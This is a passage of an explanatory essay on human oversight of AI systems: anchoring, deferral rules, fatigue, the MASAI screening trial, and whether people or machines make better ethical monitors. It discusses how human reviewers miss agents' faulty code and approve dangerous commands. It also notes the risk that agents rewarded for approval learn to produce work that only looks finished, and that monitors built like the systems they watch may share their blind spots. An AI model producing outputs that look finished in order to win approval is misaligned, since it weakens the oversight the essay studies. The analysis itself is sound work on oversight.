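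The coding experiment supports part of this argument, since participants approved faulty code that looked finished. The feedback loop is more speculative, because Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not measure it. The loop would also be weaker if a developer rewarded agents for passing independent tests instead of for winning approval. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to compare approvals with independent measures of how well people are checking.

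### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, and one of the most popular is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. This should prevent anchoring, and earlier research suggested that such measures could reduce over-reliance.

People can still give up an answer after recording it. In the heart-sound trial, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate overall than those who saw it first. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52%, about chance level, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

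Clinicians also answered first in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. But where the AI was more accurate, they wrongly overruled it more often than they wrongly deferred to it. So answering first doesn't seem to guarantee independence or good judgement about when to defer to the AI.

A hospital could still compare the recorded answers with the AI's and notice that the AI had started to fail, even if no individual doctor did. For the imaginary doctor who is right on 75% of heart sounds, the first answer would differ from the AI's on about 30% of recordings while the AI was 90% accurate, and on about 75% once it was always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions, because they can track many cases at once.

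### Making failures visible

A visible failure gets people's attention, but the effect may not last. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. Across all the tasks, participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects they encountered before seeing a visible failure and 40% of those they encountered afterwards.

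The signal also has to be explicit. A failed check stopped the programmers from continuing, and a comment described the problem. The mismatched pictures in the heart-sound trial were a signal too, but participants had to notice them and work out what they meant. Most didn't report that the AI had become less reliable. Explicit signals exist only for the kinds of error that someone has thought to test for.

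Telling people how well they did may be more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their work. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks led them to recognise the defect, though they did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

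Explanations have worked less well. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which clinicians received advice from a deliberately biased AI. They scored 61.7% with the advice alone and 63.9% when the AI also explained it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Practice without AI and separate reviewers

Regular work without AI should preserve the skills people need to check it. The results for advanced programmers make this plausible, though they do not show that practice would make a weaker programmer a better reviewer. But in the Polish study, doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, this much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also had rooms without AI, and their detection rate did not fall. Neither study compared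 doctors who did more unaided work with doctors who did less, so neither tested whether such practice helps.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who checks an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. A programmer who wants to go home has a reason to accept code that passes its tests, while a separate reviewer could have the time and incentive to look for problems the tests don't cover. But Mitchell and colleagues cite no experiment showing that separate reviewers catch more of an agent's errors.

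A separate reviewer can be anchored too, especially after reading the agent's summary and seeing that a colleague has approved the work. The coding experiment suggests that the reviewer could do better by reading the requirements and writing down what might go wrong, such as the program ignoring a refund, before opening the agent's code.

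## Whether people or machines are the more reliable ethical monitors

An ethical monitor is a person or system charged with noticing and stopping wrongful actions by other members of a team. The monitor has to notice what happened, recognise that it was wrong and then act. The evidence that people miss tumours, faulty code and dangerous commands mostly concerns noticing, so it is not enough to conclude that they are poor ethical monitors. People may fail to recognise a wrong or act on it for different reasons than they fail to notice it.

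### Arkin's case for the machine

The best-known argument for machines comes from research on weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers under the same conditions, though he didn't expect them to be perfect.

Arkin gave six reasons, most of which concern the robot as a fighter. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Its designers can leave out anger and panic. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources more quickly. It also need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Some believe this contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting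 down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the example Arkin gives.

The sixth reason is that a robot serving alongside soldiers could watch everyone on the battlefield and report any violations it saw. Its presence alone might discourage some violations. A robot doesn't need a weapon to do this, so someone who opposes autonomous weapons could still support using one as a monitor.

Emotion can restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. Arkin also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned that figure. He presents reluctance to kill as an obstacle to training soldiers, but it also protects prisoners and civilians. A machine without anger would lack this reluctance too, so its restraint would have to come entirely from its rules.

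Arkin called his own attempts to build such rules "very preliminary". Nobody had yet turned the laws of war into a form a machine could apply in real time, or built sensors and software that could reliably tell fighters from civilians.

### What the Army survey measured

Much of Arkin's evidence about people comes from a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. The sample was 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to the Army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). About 10% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian or damaged Iraqi property. The table shows some of the other answers Arkin reports.

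| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

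*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives lower figures for the same soldiers. It puts the share who would report a comrade at 44% for injuring or killing an innocent person and 31% for destroying property.

Both sets of figures are alarming, but neither has much to do with attention. A soldier who watches a friend beat a prisoner and says nothing has noticed the abuse. A robot would help because it has no friends in the unit, and it would help just as much if the soldiers were fully alert. Survey respondents also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do, and the survey did not compare them with a machine.

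Research on soldiers offers some evidence about how strain affects conduct. According to Harben, soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. In a later survey of one brigade, Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they took combat into account. Heavy combat is a strain, but it probably also brings soldiers into more tense encounters with civilians, so these figures can't show how much of the misconduct was caused by strain.

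The same researchers tested whether training helps. Officers in the brigade led their soldiers through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 36.0% of 397 soldiers said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a noncombatant. About three months later, 58.9% of a second sample of 421 said they would. The share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%.

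The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just heard from their officers that reporting matters knew which answer was expected. Still, it suggests that there is more room to improve willingness to report than attention. Suppose a soldier notices 90% of the abuses nearby and recognises 90% of those as wrong (both figures are invented), then reports 36% of the ones recognised. That soldier reports 29% of all nearby abuses. Perfect attention would raise this to only 32%, but the willingness to report that Warner and colleagues found after training would raise it to 48%.

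Arkin thought it unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. The brigade's results count against the strongest version of that view, although two soldiers in five did not say they would report a comrade. A robot's reports would also have to go to somebody, and some leaders might ignore them. In the 2006 survey, more than a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their leaders had made it clear that they must not mistreat civilians.

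### Parole before and after lunch

Few people who supervise AI systems are in combat, so it matters whether ordinary mental work also makes moral decisions worse. The most famous evidence that it does comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, for about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and lunch.

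At the start of each session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Rejections did seem easier. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

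The result means little if weaker cases tended to come up later in a session. Danziger and colleagues argued that this was unlikely, because the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and judges chose their breaks without knowing what the next cases were. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in 2011 that prisoners heard soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. If lawyers improve a prisoner's chances, some of the fall would be because prisoners heard later were less likely to have one.

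In another objection, Glöckner (2016) used simulations in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* to argue that the original analysis overestimated the size of the effect. Judges may want to finish a session by a certain time and so avoid starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings take longer, so the last places in a session would fill up with rejections even if no judge ever got tired.

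A simplified session shows how this could work. A judge has 30 minutes and grants 36% of requests, whatever the time of day. Favourable rulings take 7.4 minutes and rejections take 5.2. Four cases always fit, but a fifth fits only if at most one of the five rulings is favourable. In sessions with a fifth ruling, that ruling favours the prisoner only 15% of the time, compared with 36% for the first four rulings across all sessions. However, the judge would have to know in advance that a case will be long, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared.

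A drop to nearly zero is also hard to believe because people who sat through hearings every day might be expected to notice if almost no prisoner got parole just before lunch. Danziger and colleagues surveyed judges, criminologists and social workers from the parole boards and found that none of these groups knew about the effect. The researchers took this as reassurance that nobody was manipulating the order of hearings.

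Two of the original researchers later gathered more data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. As in the original study, the share of prisoners granted parole fell as a session went on, this time from about 60% to about 30%. After checks that included analysing prisoners with and without a lawyer separately, the researchers concluded that lawyers did not explain the pattern. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were working towards a fixed finishing time.

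This is useful support, though not from an independent team. According to the 2011 paper, the order of cases depended on when the lawyers arrived, while Meier and colleagues report officials as saying that the prison service set it at random. The newer study left out cases that the board postponed for administrative reasons, while the older one counted decisions to review a case later as rejections. These made up nearly half of its rejections, so part of the original drop may have come from judges putting decisions off.

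A prisoner's place in the queue probably mattered, but roughly half as much as the famous figures suggest. Nobody knows whether the cause was fatigue, hunger or mood, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the *earlier* applicants.

The late rejections may also have increased reoffending, even though denying parole seemed the cautious default. Meier and colleagues estimate that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole lowered the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 points.

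If strain pushes people towards the easiest option, its effect on an ethical monitor depends on which option is easiest in that job. The judges became harsher because it was easier to say no. Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands later in a session, when clicking "approve" was the quickest way to continue working. A machine would give the same ruling before and after lunch, but that wouldn't make the ruling right, since a machine that rejected every prisoner would also be consistent.

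### Clear rules and disputed values

Some wrongs break a clear rule. The Geneva Conventions protect enemy soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, so a drone that films someone shooting such a soldier has probably recorded a war crime. Sparrow and Henschke, in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, note that circumstances can make a machine's task easier. In a particular battle, every enemy tank or submarine may be a lawful target, and existing AI can distinguish these from civilian objects. An army can test a monitor on such cases by staging violations among innocent events, then counting the violations it catches and the false alarms it raises.

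In other cases the rule is clear but the facts depend on context. The brigade's training included a scene from *Black Hawk Down* in which soldiers must work out whether a child is an enemy fighter. In *Responsible (use of) AI*, Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) at the US Air Force's laboratory thought that AI was then poorly suited to understanding such context. They wanted people and AI to share the burden of behaving ethically, and feared that talk of "ethical AI" would lead people to expect too much of the machine. They were writing mainly about simpler systems that inherit their makers' values and have no social awareness. Current language models can take in far more of a situation, so the objection about context is now weaker.

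Better models do not remove the difficulty when people disagree about values. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Two honest commanders can agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether the harm was excessive. A test can then measure only how often a monitor agrees with some chosen group. If a panel of officers splits 60 to 40, a machine that gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score, but this doesn't show that the majority was right. Opinion polls can't settle who is right either, since answers change with the wording of the question.

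Parole decisions have the same problem. Danziger and colleagues could show that the judges were inconsistent, but they could not tell which of the 1,112 rulings were wrong.

Even where the right answer is known, recent comparisons between people and AI have had mixed results. People did much better than Sonnet on Shi and colleagues' questions about household robots, but much worse than the AI classifier in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

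Shi and colleagues asked their raters directly whether a task was safe, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and had to notice for themselves that a command needed checking. People may be fairly good at judging a case they are shown, but much worse at noticing that something needs judging. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments involved different systems and different dangers.

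People also don't always have the advantage on questions of value. AI help greatly improved the raters' answers to Shi and colleagues' questions about treating groups of people differently, but somebody had to decide beforehand which answers counted as right.

### One mistake, many copies

A machine doesn't tire, but it can make the same mistake everywhere it is used. If three people watch a patrol, each misses 20% of abuses, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same abuse less than 1% of the time. Three copies of a machine that misses only 5% will all miss the same 5% if they receive the same information. The three people therefore catch more abuses together, even though each is less reliable than the machine.

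Different models tend to fail on the same cases, which limits the benefit of using more than one. The problem is probably worse when a monitor is built like the system it watches, because whatever caused the system to misjudge a situation may also cause the monitor to treat the resulting conduct as normal.

There are good replies on Arkin's side. People's failures are correlated too. Soldiers in one unit share loyalties, habits and a commander, so they are hardly independent witnesses, and 11% of the soldiers in the 2006 survey said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the job done. A machine's repeated mistake is also easier to find, and an engineer can correct it in every copy at once, while an army has to retrain its soldiers a few at a time.

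The reply works best for clear violations. A staged test can expose a monitor that keeps overlooking shootings of wounded prisoners. But if the monitor consistently gives too little weight to civilian lives, engineers may not agree that anything needs fixing. Human commanders would at least disagree with one another, which might start an argument about who was right.

People may also be less willing to forgive a machine than a person. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI teammate was told to avoid collateral damage in an air strike but caused a lot of it. Neither an apology nor a denial from the AI restored people's trust. People will be less likely to act on warnings from a monitor they no longer trust, even if it is accurate.

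### Machines that watch or direct people

Machines already monitor people at work. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* describes long-haul trucking, where sensors report a driver's speed, route and driving to a logistics program that may penalise the driver automatically. Speed limits are an easy case because the program only has to compare the driver's speed with the limit.

Abuse by soldiers is rarer and harder to define, which would make false alarms a serious problem. If ten of 10,000 encounters between troops and civilians involved abuse, a machine that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the other encounters would produce about 109 reports, of which only nine would be genuine. Someone would still have to judge each report. An investigator who found one false alarm after another might begin to dismiss the reports unread, and one who trusted the machine too much might punish innocent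 soldiers.

Machines could also monitor other machines on people's behalf. A 2016 proposal calls for AI "oversight programs" to audit the programs that run driverless cars and other devices, on the grounds that people can't trace how those programs reach their decisions. One type, an "ethics bot", would infer its owner's values from the owner's behaviour. If someone buys recycled paper and donates to environmental groups, for example, the bot would tell their car to save fuel. The owner could overrule it at any time.

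A program that learns values from people's conduct would spare them from making hundreds of small ethical choices, and it may be good enough for a car or a thermostat. But it would be a poor ethical monitor because it will learn bad conduct too. In a platoon that often mistreats civilians, it would classify mistreating civilians as acceptable.

In Sparrow and Henschke's "minotaur" teams, the machine directs the people. They expect such teams because AI has advanced faster at planning and choosing targets than robots have at moving through mud or loading a gun. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software telling workers what to fetch and where to find it. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, they argue that armies may end up with the same arrangement without deciding to, because soldiers will rarely contradict an AI adviser that is usually right and can see more of the battlefield, and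 will gradually come to treat its advice as orders. They suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's example of a centaur, may already be a minotaur, because the person who approves each target is unlikely to disagree with the machine.

They take the moral case for minotaurs seriously. A faster and better-informed commander could prevent soldiers from firing on their own side and could expose fewer of them to danger. If the cause is just, there is also a moral reason to field the force most likely to win.

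They consider two objections to this. The first comes from Immanuel Kant's philosophy, which holds that people must never be used merely as tools. It is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier the respect this requires. The second comes from the republican tradition in political thought, which holds that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. A machine's power over soldiers may always be arbitrary, because the machine can't take part in the exchange of reasons by which people justify their decisions to each other.

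Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both objections but doubt that they apply only to machines. Human generals also send soldiers to their deaths for a larger purpose, sometimes without explaining why. Two concerns remain. Putting machines in command feels like treating them as more important than people, and it is unclear whom a dead soldier's parents should blame.

Arkin's monitor avoids most of these objections as long as it only reports what it detects. It becomes more like a commander if it can also stop a soldier from firing, and more so if its reports determine who is punished. Sparrow and Henschke add that anyone who thinks it is wrong for machines to give people orders will struggle to explain why machines should be allowed to kill people.

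## Dividing cases between person and machine

A machine can also direct people's work more mildly, by choosing which cases they see. A hospital could let software read the scans that are easy for it and pass the rest to a radiologist. Researchers call this deferral. Some social media companies moderate posts similarly, with an algorithm filtering out obvious violations and people screening everything else.

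### The deferral rule

Since the 1950s, engineers have studied classifiers that can decline to answer. The simplest kind declines whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of who takes over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that whoever then has to decide the case may be worse at it than the machine.

Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the software should answer these cases itself, even when its confidence is low, rather than passing them to the doctor. It should pass on more cases of the diseases the doctor knows well, even when its own confidence is fairly high. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients, less biased software should probably pass on fewer of that group's cases.

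Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this idea into a formula. With the cost of the person's time included, the software should pass on case x if

e_person(x) + c(x) < e_machine(x)

Here e_person(x) is the probability that the person gets a case like x wrong, and e_machine(x) is the same probability for the machine. The cost of the person's time, c(x), is expressed as a fraction of the damage a mistake does, so that it can be compared with the error probabilities. If a review costs $10 and a mistake does $100 of damage, c(x) is 0.1.

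The rule works because each case adds its own expected loss to the total, so the total is lowest when each case goes to the person or machine with the lower expected loss on that case.

The difficult part is estimating the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "pass it on" to the list of diagnoses the software can choose from, and training rewards that choice on cases the person judged correctly. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this training leads to the best possible rule.

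The method also trains the software to diagnose and to defer at the same time. Software that will handle only some cases should become good at those, even if it gets worse at the ones a person will take. Hemmer and colleagues' second AI, which did well on pictures that people found hard, worked better with people for a similar reason.

A deferral rule assigns each case to the person or the machine before the person has looked at it, so it uses less information than the rules that Shi and colleagues tried, which gave weak results. But with a deferral rule, the person doesn't have to look at every case.

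### A worked example

Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 cases. It has high confidence in 900 and gets 1% of those wrong, which is nine errors. It has low confidence in the other 100 and gets 20% of those wrong, which is 20 errors. If the machine decides every case, it makes 29 errors, an error rate of 2.9%.

Now suppose the machine passes the 100 uncertain cases to a person. The table shows the results for a fresh person, who gets 5% of them wrong, and a tired person, who gets 15% wrong. The last row shows the result if the machine gets 5% of its "sure" cases wrong instead of 1%.

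| | Errors in 900 "sure" cases | Errors in 100 uncertain cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 9 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Machine and fresh person | 9 | 5 | 1.4% |
| Machine and tired person | 9 | 15 | 2.4% |
| Overconfident machine and fresh person | 45 | 5 | 5.0% |

The fresh person halves the errors by reviewing only a tenth of the cases. Even the tired person reduces errors, but whether the reduction justifies passing cases on depends on c(x). If c(x) is 0.1, the fresh person's total is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, less than the machine's 0.20, so the machine should pass on the uncertain cases. The tired person's total is 0.25, so the machine should keep them.

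The machine alone causes $2,900 of damage. Adding the fresh person lowers the total, including the cost of reviews, to $2,400, while adding the tired person raises it to $3,400. Each mistake would do far more than $100 of damage if it meant a missed cancer, and then even the tired person would be worth consulting.

### When the machine's confidence is misplaced

The last row of the table could describe a hospital that has bought a new scanner. The software's confidence is unchanged, but it now makes five times as many mistakes on the scans it classifies as easy. It never passes these scans to the radiologist, so 45 errors would remain even if the radiologist never made a mistake.

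The uncertain cases also don't show that anything has changed. To detect the fault, the hospital has to check some of the cases the software was sure about. In a random sample of 200 of these, it should expect about two errors if the software is working properly and about ten if the software has the new fault.

A machine's confidence can also stop predicting its errors while its overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose it still makes 29 errors, but gets 2.9% of cases wrong whether it is sure or not. If a person gets 5% of the deferred cases wrong, the total rises to about 31 errors, so deferral makes the results worse even with a rested person.

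Two AI agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human help. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to qualify for use at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Presumably Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

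Google's mammography software has already encountered the kind of change that the new scanner illustrates. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites, in which the software did not affect the women's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the software's threshold had to be reset. If the hospitals had been relying on the software to clear scans, they could have been using the wrong threshold without knowing it.

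### Reviewers who tire

The argument for the deferral rule assumes that passing one case to a person has no effect on how well they judge the next. That isn't true if people tire as they work, because a case the radiologist reads at ten o'clock may make her slightly worse at reading another at eleven.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built fatigue into the rule for dividing cases. In their simulation, the person improves briefly while warming up and then gets worse with every case the software passes on. The software counts these cases and learns when to save the person's attention for later. It also has to keep the person's share of the work within set limits, whereas Turan used a model of a tiring reviewer to look for the best share to refer.

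Zhang and colleagues compared their method with four others that do not account for fatigue, using a score that averages accuracy over different ways of splitting the work. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, their method scored 74.0 and the best of the others scored 71.0. The gap was smaller on slides of colon tissue, where their method scored 84.1 and the best of the others scored 83.2.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, November 2026) describes a second method, which tracks the person's performance instead of counting cases. The software learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session. It also receives feedback on whether the person got earlier cases right, but only for cases it passed to the person.

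Mou and colleagues tested this on photographs, with simulated people based on three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the team's accuracy rose from 90.4% with an ordinary deferral rule to 93.7%. They also replayed each annotator's 200 real answers, and the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last could easily be due to chance.

Surprisingly, the feedback hardly mattered in the simulations. Without it, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because the software had already learned when each person tended to get worse. This is encouraging for medicine, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was right. Feedback did help more when a person had an unusually bad spell.

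But the software can be slow to detect when someone recovers. If it stops passing cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence about her. Mou and colleagues suggest passing her an occasional case to check whether she has recovered. They also warn that an employer could use the software's records to monitor individual workers.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations with fatigue built in. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue in their chest X-ray test to make the differences between methods easier to see. Zhang and colleagues tested a fatigue curve from a real study, in which radiologists' detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but the much larger English study found no significant fall over as many as 200. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who stayed accurate throughout, dividing the cases had no clear benefit over giving them all to the person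 or all to the machine. A hospital should therefore check whether its own radiologists become less accurate during the day before buying software that divides cases to account for fatigue.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. The analysis excluded 19 of them.

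In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

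The main outcome was how many women had an interval cancer, which is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The table combines the trial paper's results with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

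| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. They met to discuss difficult cases about equally often in both groups.

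#### What non-inferiority means

AusDoc's headline overstates the trial's findings. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers.

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the method passed. The best estimate is a 12% fall in interval cancers, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, including no difference.

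The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively, and the numbers are so small that the differences could be due to chance.

#### The extra cancers

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed during follow-up without AI.

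Finding the extra cancers could be very good for the women concerned, because cancer is easier to treat when found early. But some of these cancers might never have caused any harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits early detection but doesn't prove it. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if the AI found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find next time.

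#### What the trial left out

MASAI had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone, so the trial can't show synergy. It also had no group read by a single radiologist without AI, so it can't separate the benefit of the AI's marks from the effect of sending some scans to a second reader.

MASAI didn't test strict deferral either, because the AI determined only how many radiologists would read each mammogram and never decided a case itself. Gommers told reporters that the trial doesn't support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The results come from one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

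For a hospital that now uses two radiologists, though, this is the relevant comparison. The hospital can use far less of their time, with good evidence that screening won't get much worse and some evidence that it will get better.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

The next step would be to let the AI clear the lowest-risk scans by itself. Researchers have mostly studied this by running AI on old scans with known outcomes.

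Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss one such study of 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme. If radiologists had read only the scans that the AI rated as high-risk, they would have had about 70% less reading to do, but the AI would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

Suppose this happened in a programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women, the rate in MASAI's control group. For every 100,000 women screened, the AI would wrongly clear about 13 who had a detectable cancer. But radiologists would have more time for the remaining scans, and might find cancers there that they would otherwise have missed. The study of old scans can't show whether they would.

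In other studies, the AI cleared between 20% and 70% of the scans, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review. Some designs also let the AI recall the highest-risk women without consulting a radiologist, so people read only the scans in between. This is closer to the worked example, where the machine handles every case it classifies with high confidence, good or bad.

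The British study of Google's software tested the AI alone on 115,973 old mammograms and followed what happened to the women over 39 months. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers, while the first radiologist to read each scan caught 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, but the difference was within the limit the researchers had set. Both sensitivities are much lower than in MASAI, probably in part because the longer follow-up includes cancers that were barely visible, or not there at all, on the day of the scan.

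These figures make it plausible that software could safely clear some mammograms without a radiologist. But they compare the AI with one radiologist, while European programmes normally use two.

Results for chest X-rays are similar. The 2026 review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI could handle an average of 42.3% of X-rays without a radiologist, though the figure ranged from 15% to almost 100%, depending mainly on how many patients were ill. In a study of over half a million real cases, the figure was 54.8%. The AI's average sensitivity was 97.8%, so it would miss about two in every 100 abnormal X-rays. Radiologists' sensitivity in the studies the review cites ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, but it depended heavily on their experience and the disease, so the AI and radiologist figures aren't directly comparable.

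A larger trial of AI in breast screening is starting in England. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### When the machine checks the clinician

The order can also be reversed, so that a person makes each decision and the machine checks for mistakes in the background. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues tested this at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study.

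The tool, called AI Consult, read the clinician's notes during a visit. It showed a green signal if it found no problem, a yellow one if it had a suggestion and a red one if it detected a possible danger to the patient. Clinicians had to look at a red warning before going on, but they still made the decision.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors then rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the groups.

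This is good evidence that background checking can help in ordinary clinics, where clinicians are busy and patients have varied complaints. However, the raters judged each visit from the written record, so a warning that prompted a clinician to write better notes could have improved the ratings without improving the care. Showing an effect on health would take a larger trial or one with sicker patients.

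Breast screening programmes have tried the same order of work. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked. This kind of check can catch missed cancers but can't prevent needless recalls, because nobody rechecks the women the first readers decided to recall.

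In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader. Any scan above a set risk score went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither of the first two readers had found anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional screening.

### How each arrangement uses human attention

These arrangements put very different demands on people. The table compares them with the common arrangement in which a person approves everything a machine proposes.

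| Arrangement | What the person looks at | Main risk to attention |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | Every case, with the machine's answer in view | Errors are rare and the answer looks finished |
| Deferral | Only the cases the machine passes on | Every case is hard, and the rest are out of sight |
| Routing, as in MASAI | Every case, with a second reader for the riskiest | One reader faces a long run of scans with very few cancers |
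| Background checking | Every case, then the machine's warnings | Too many false alarms |

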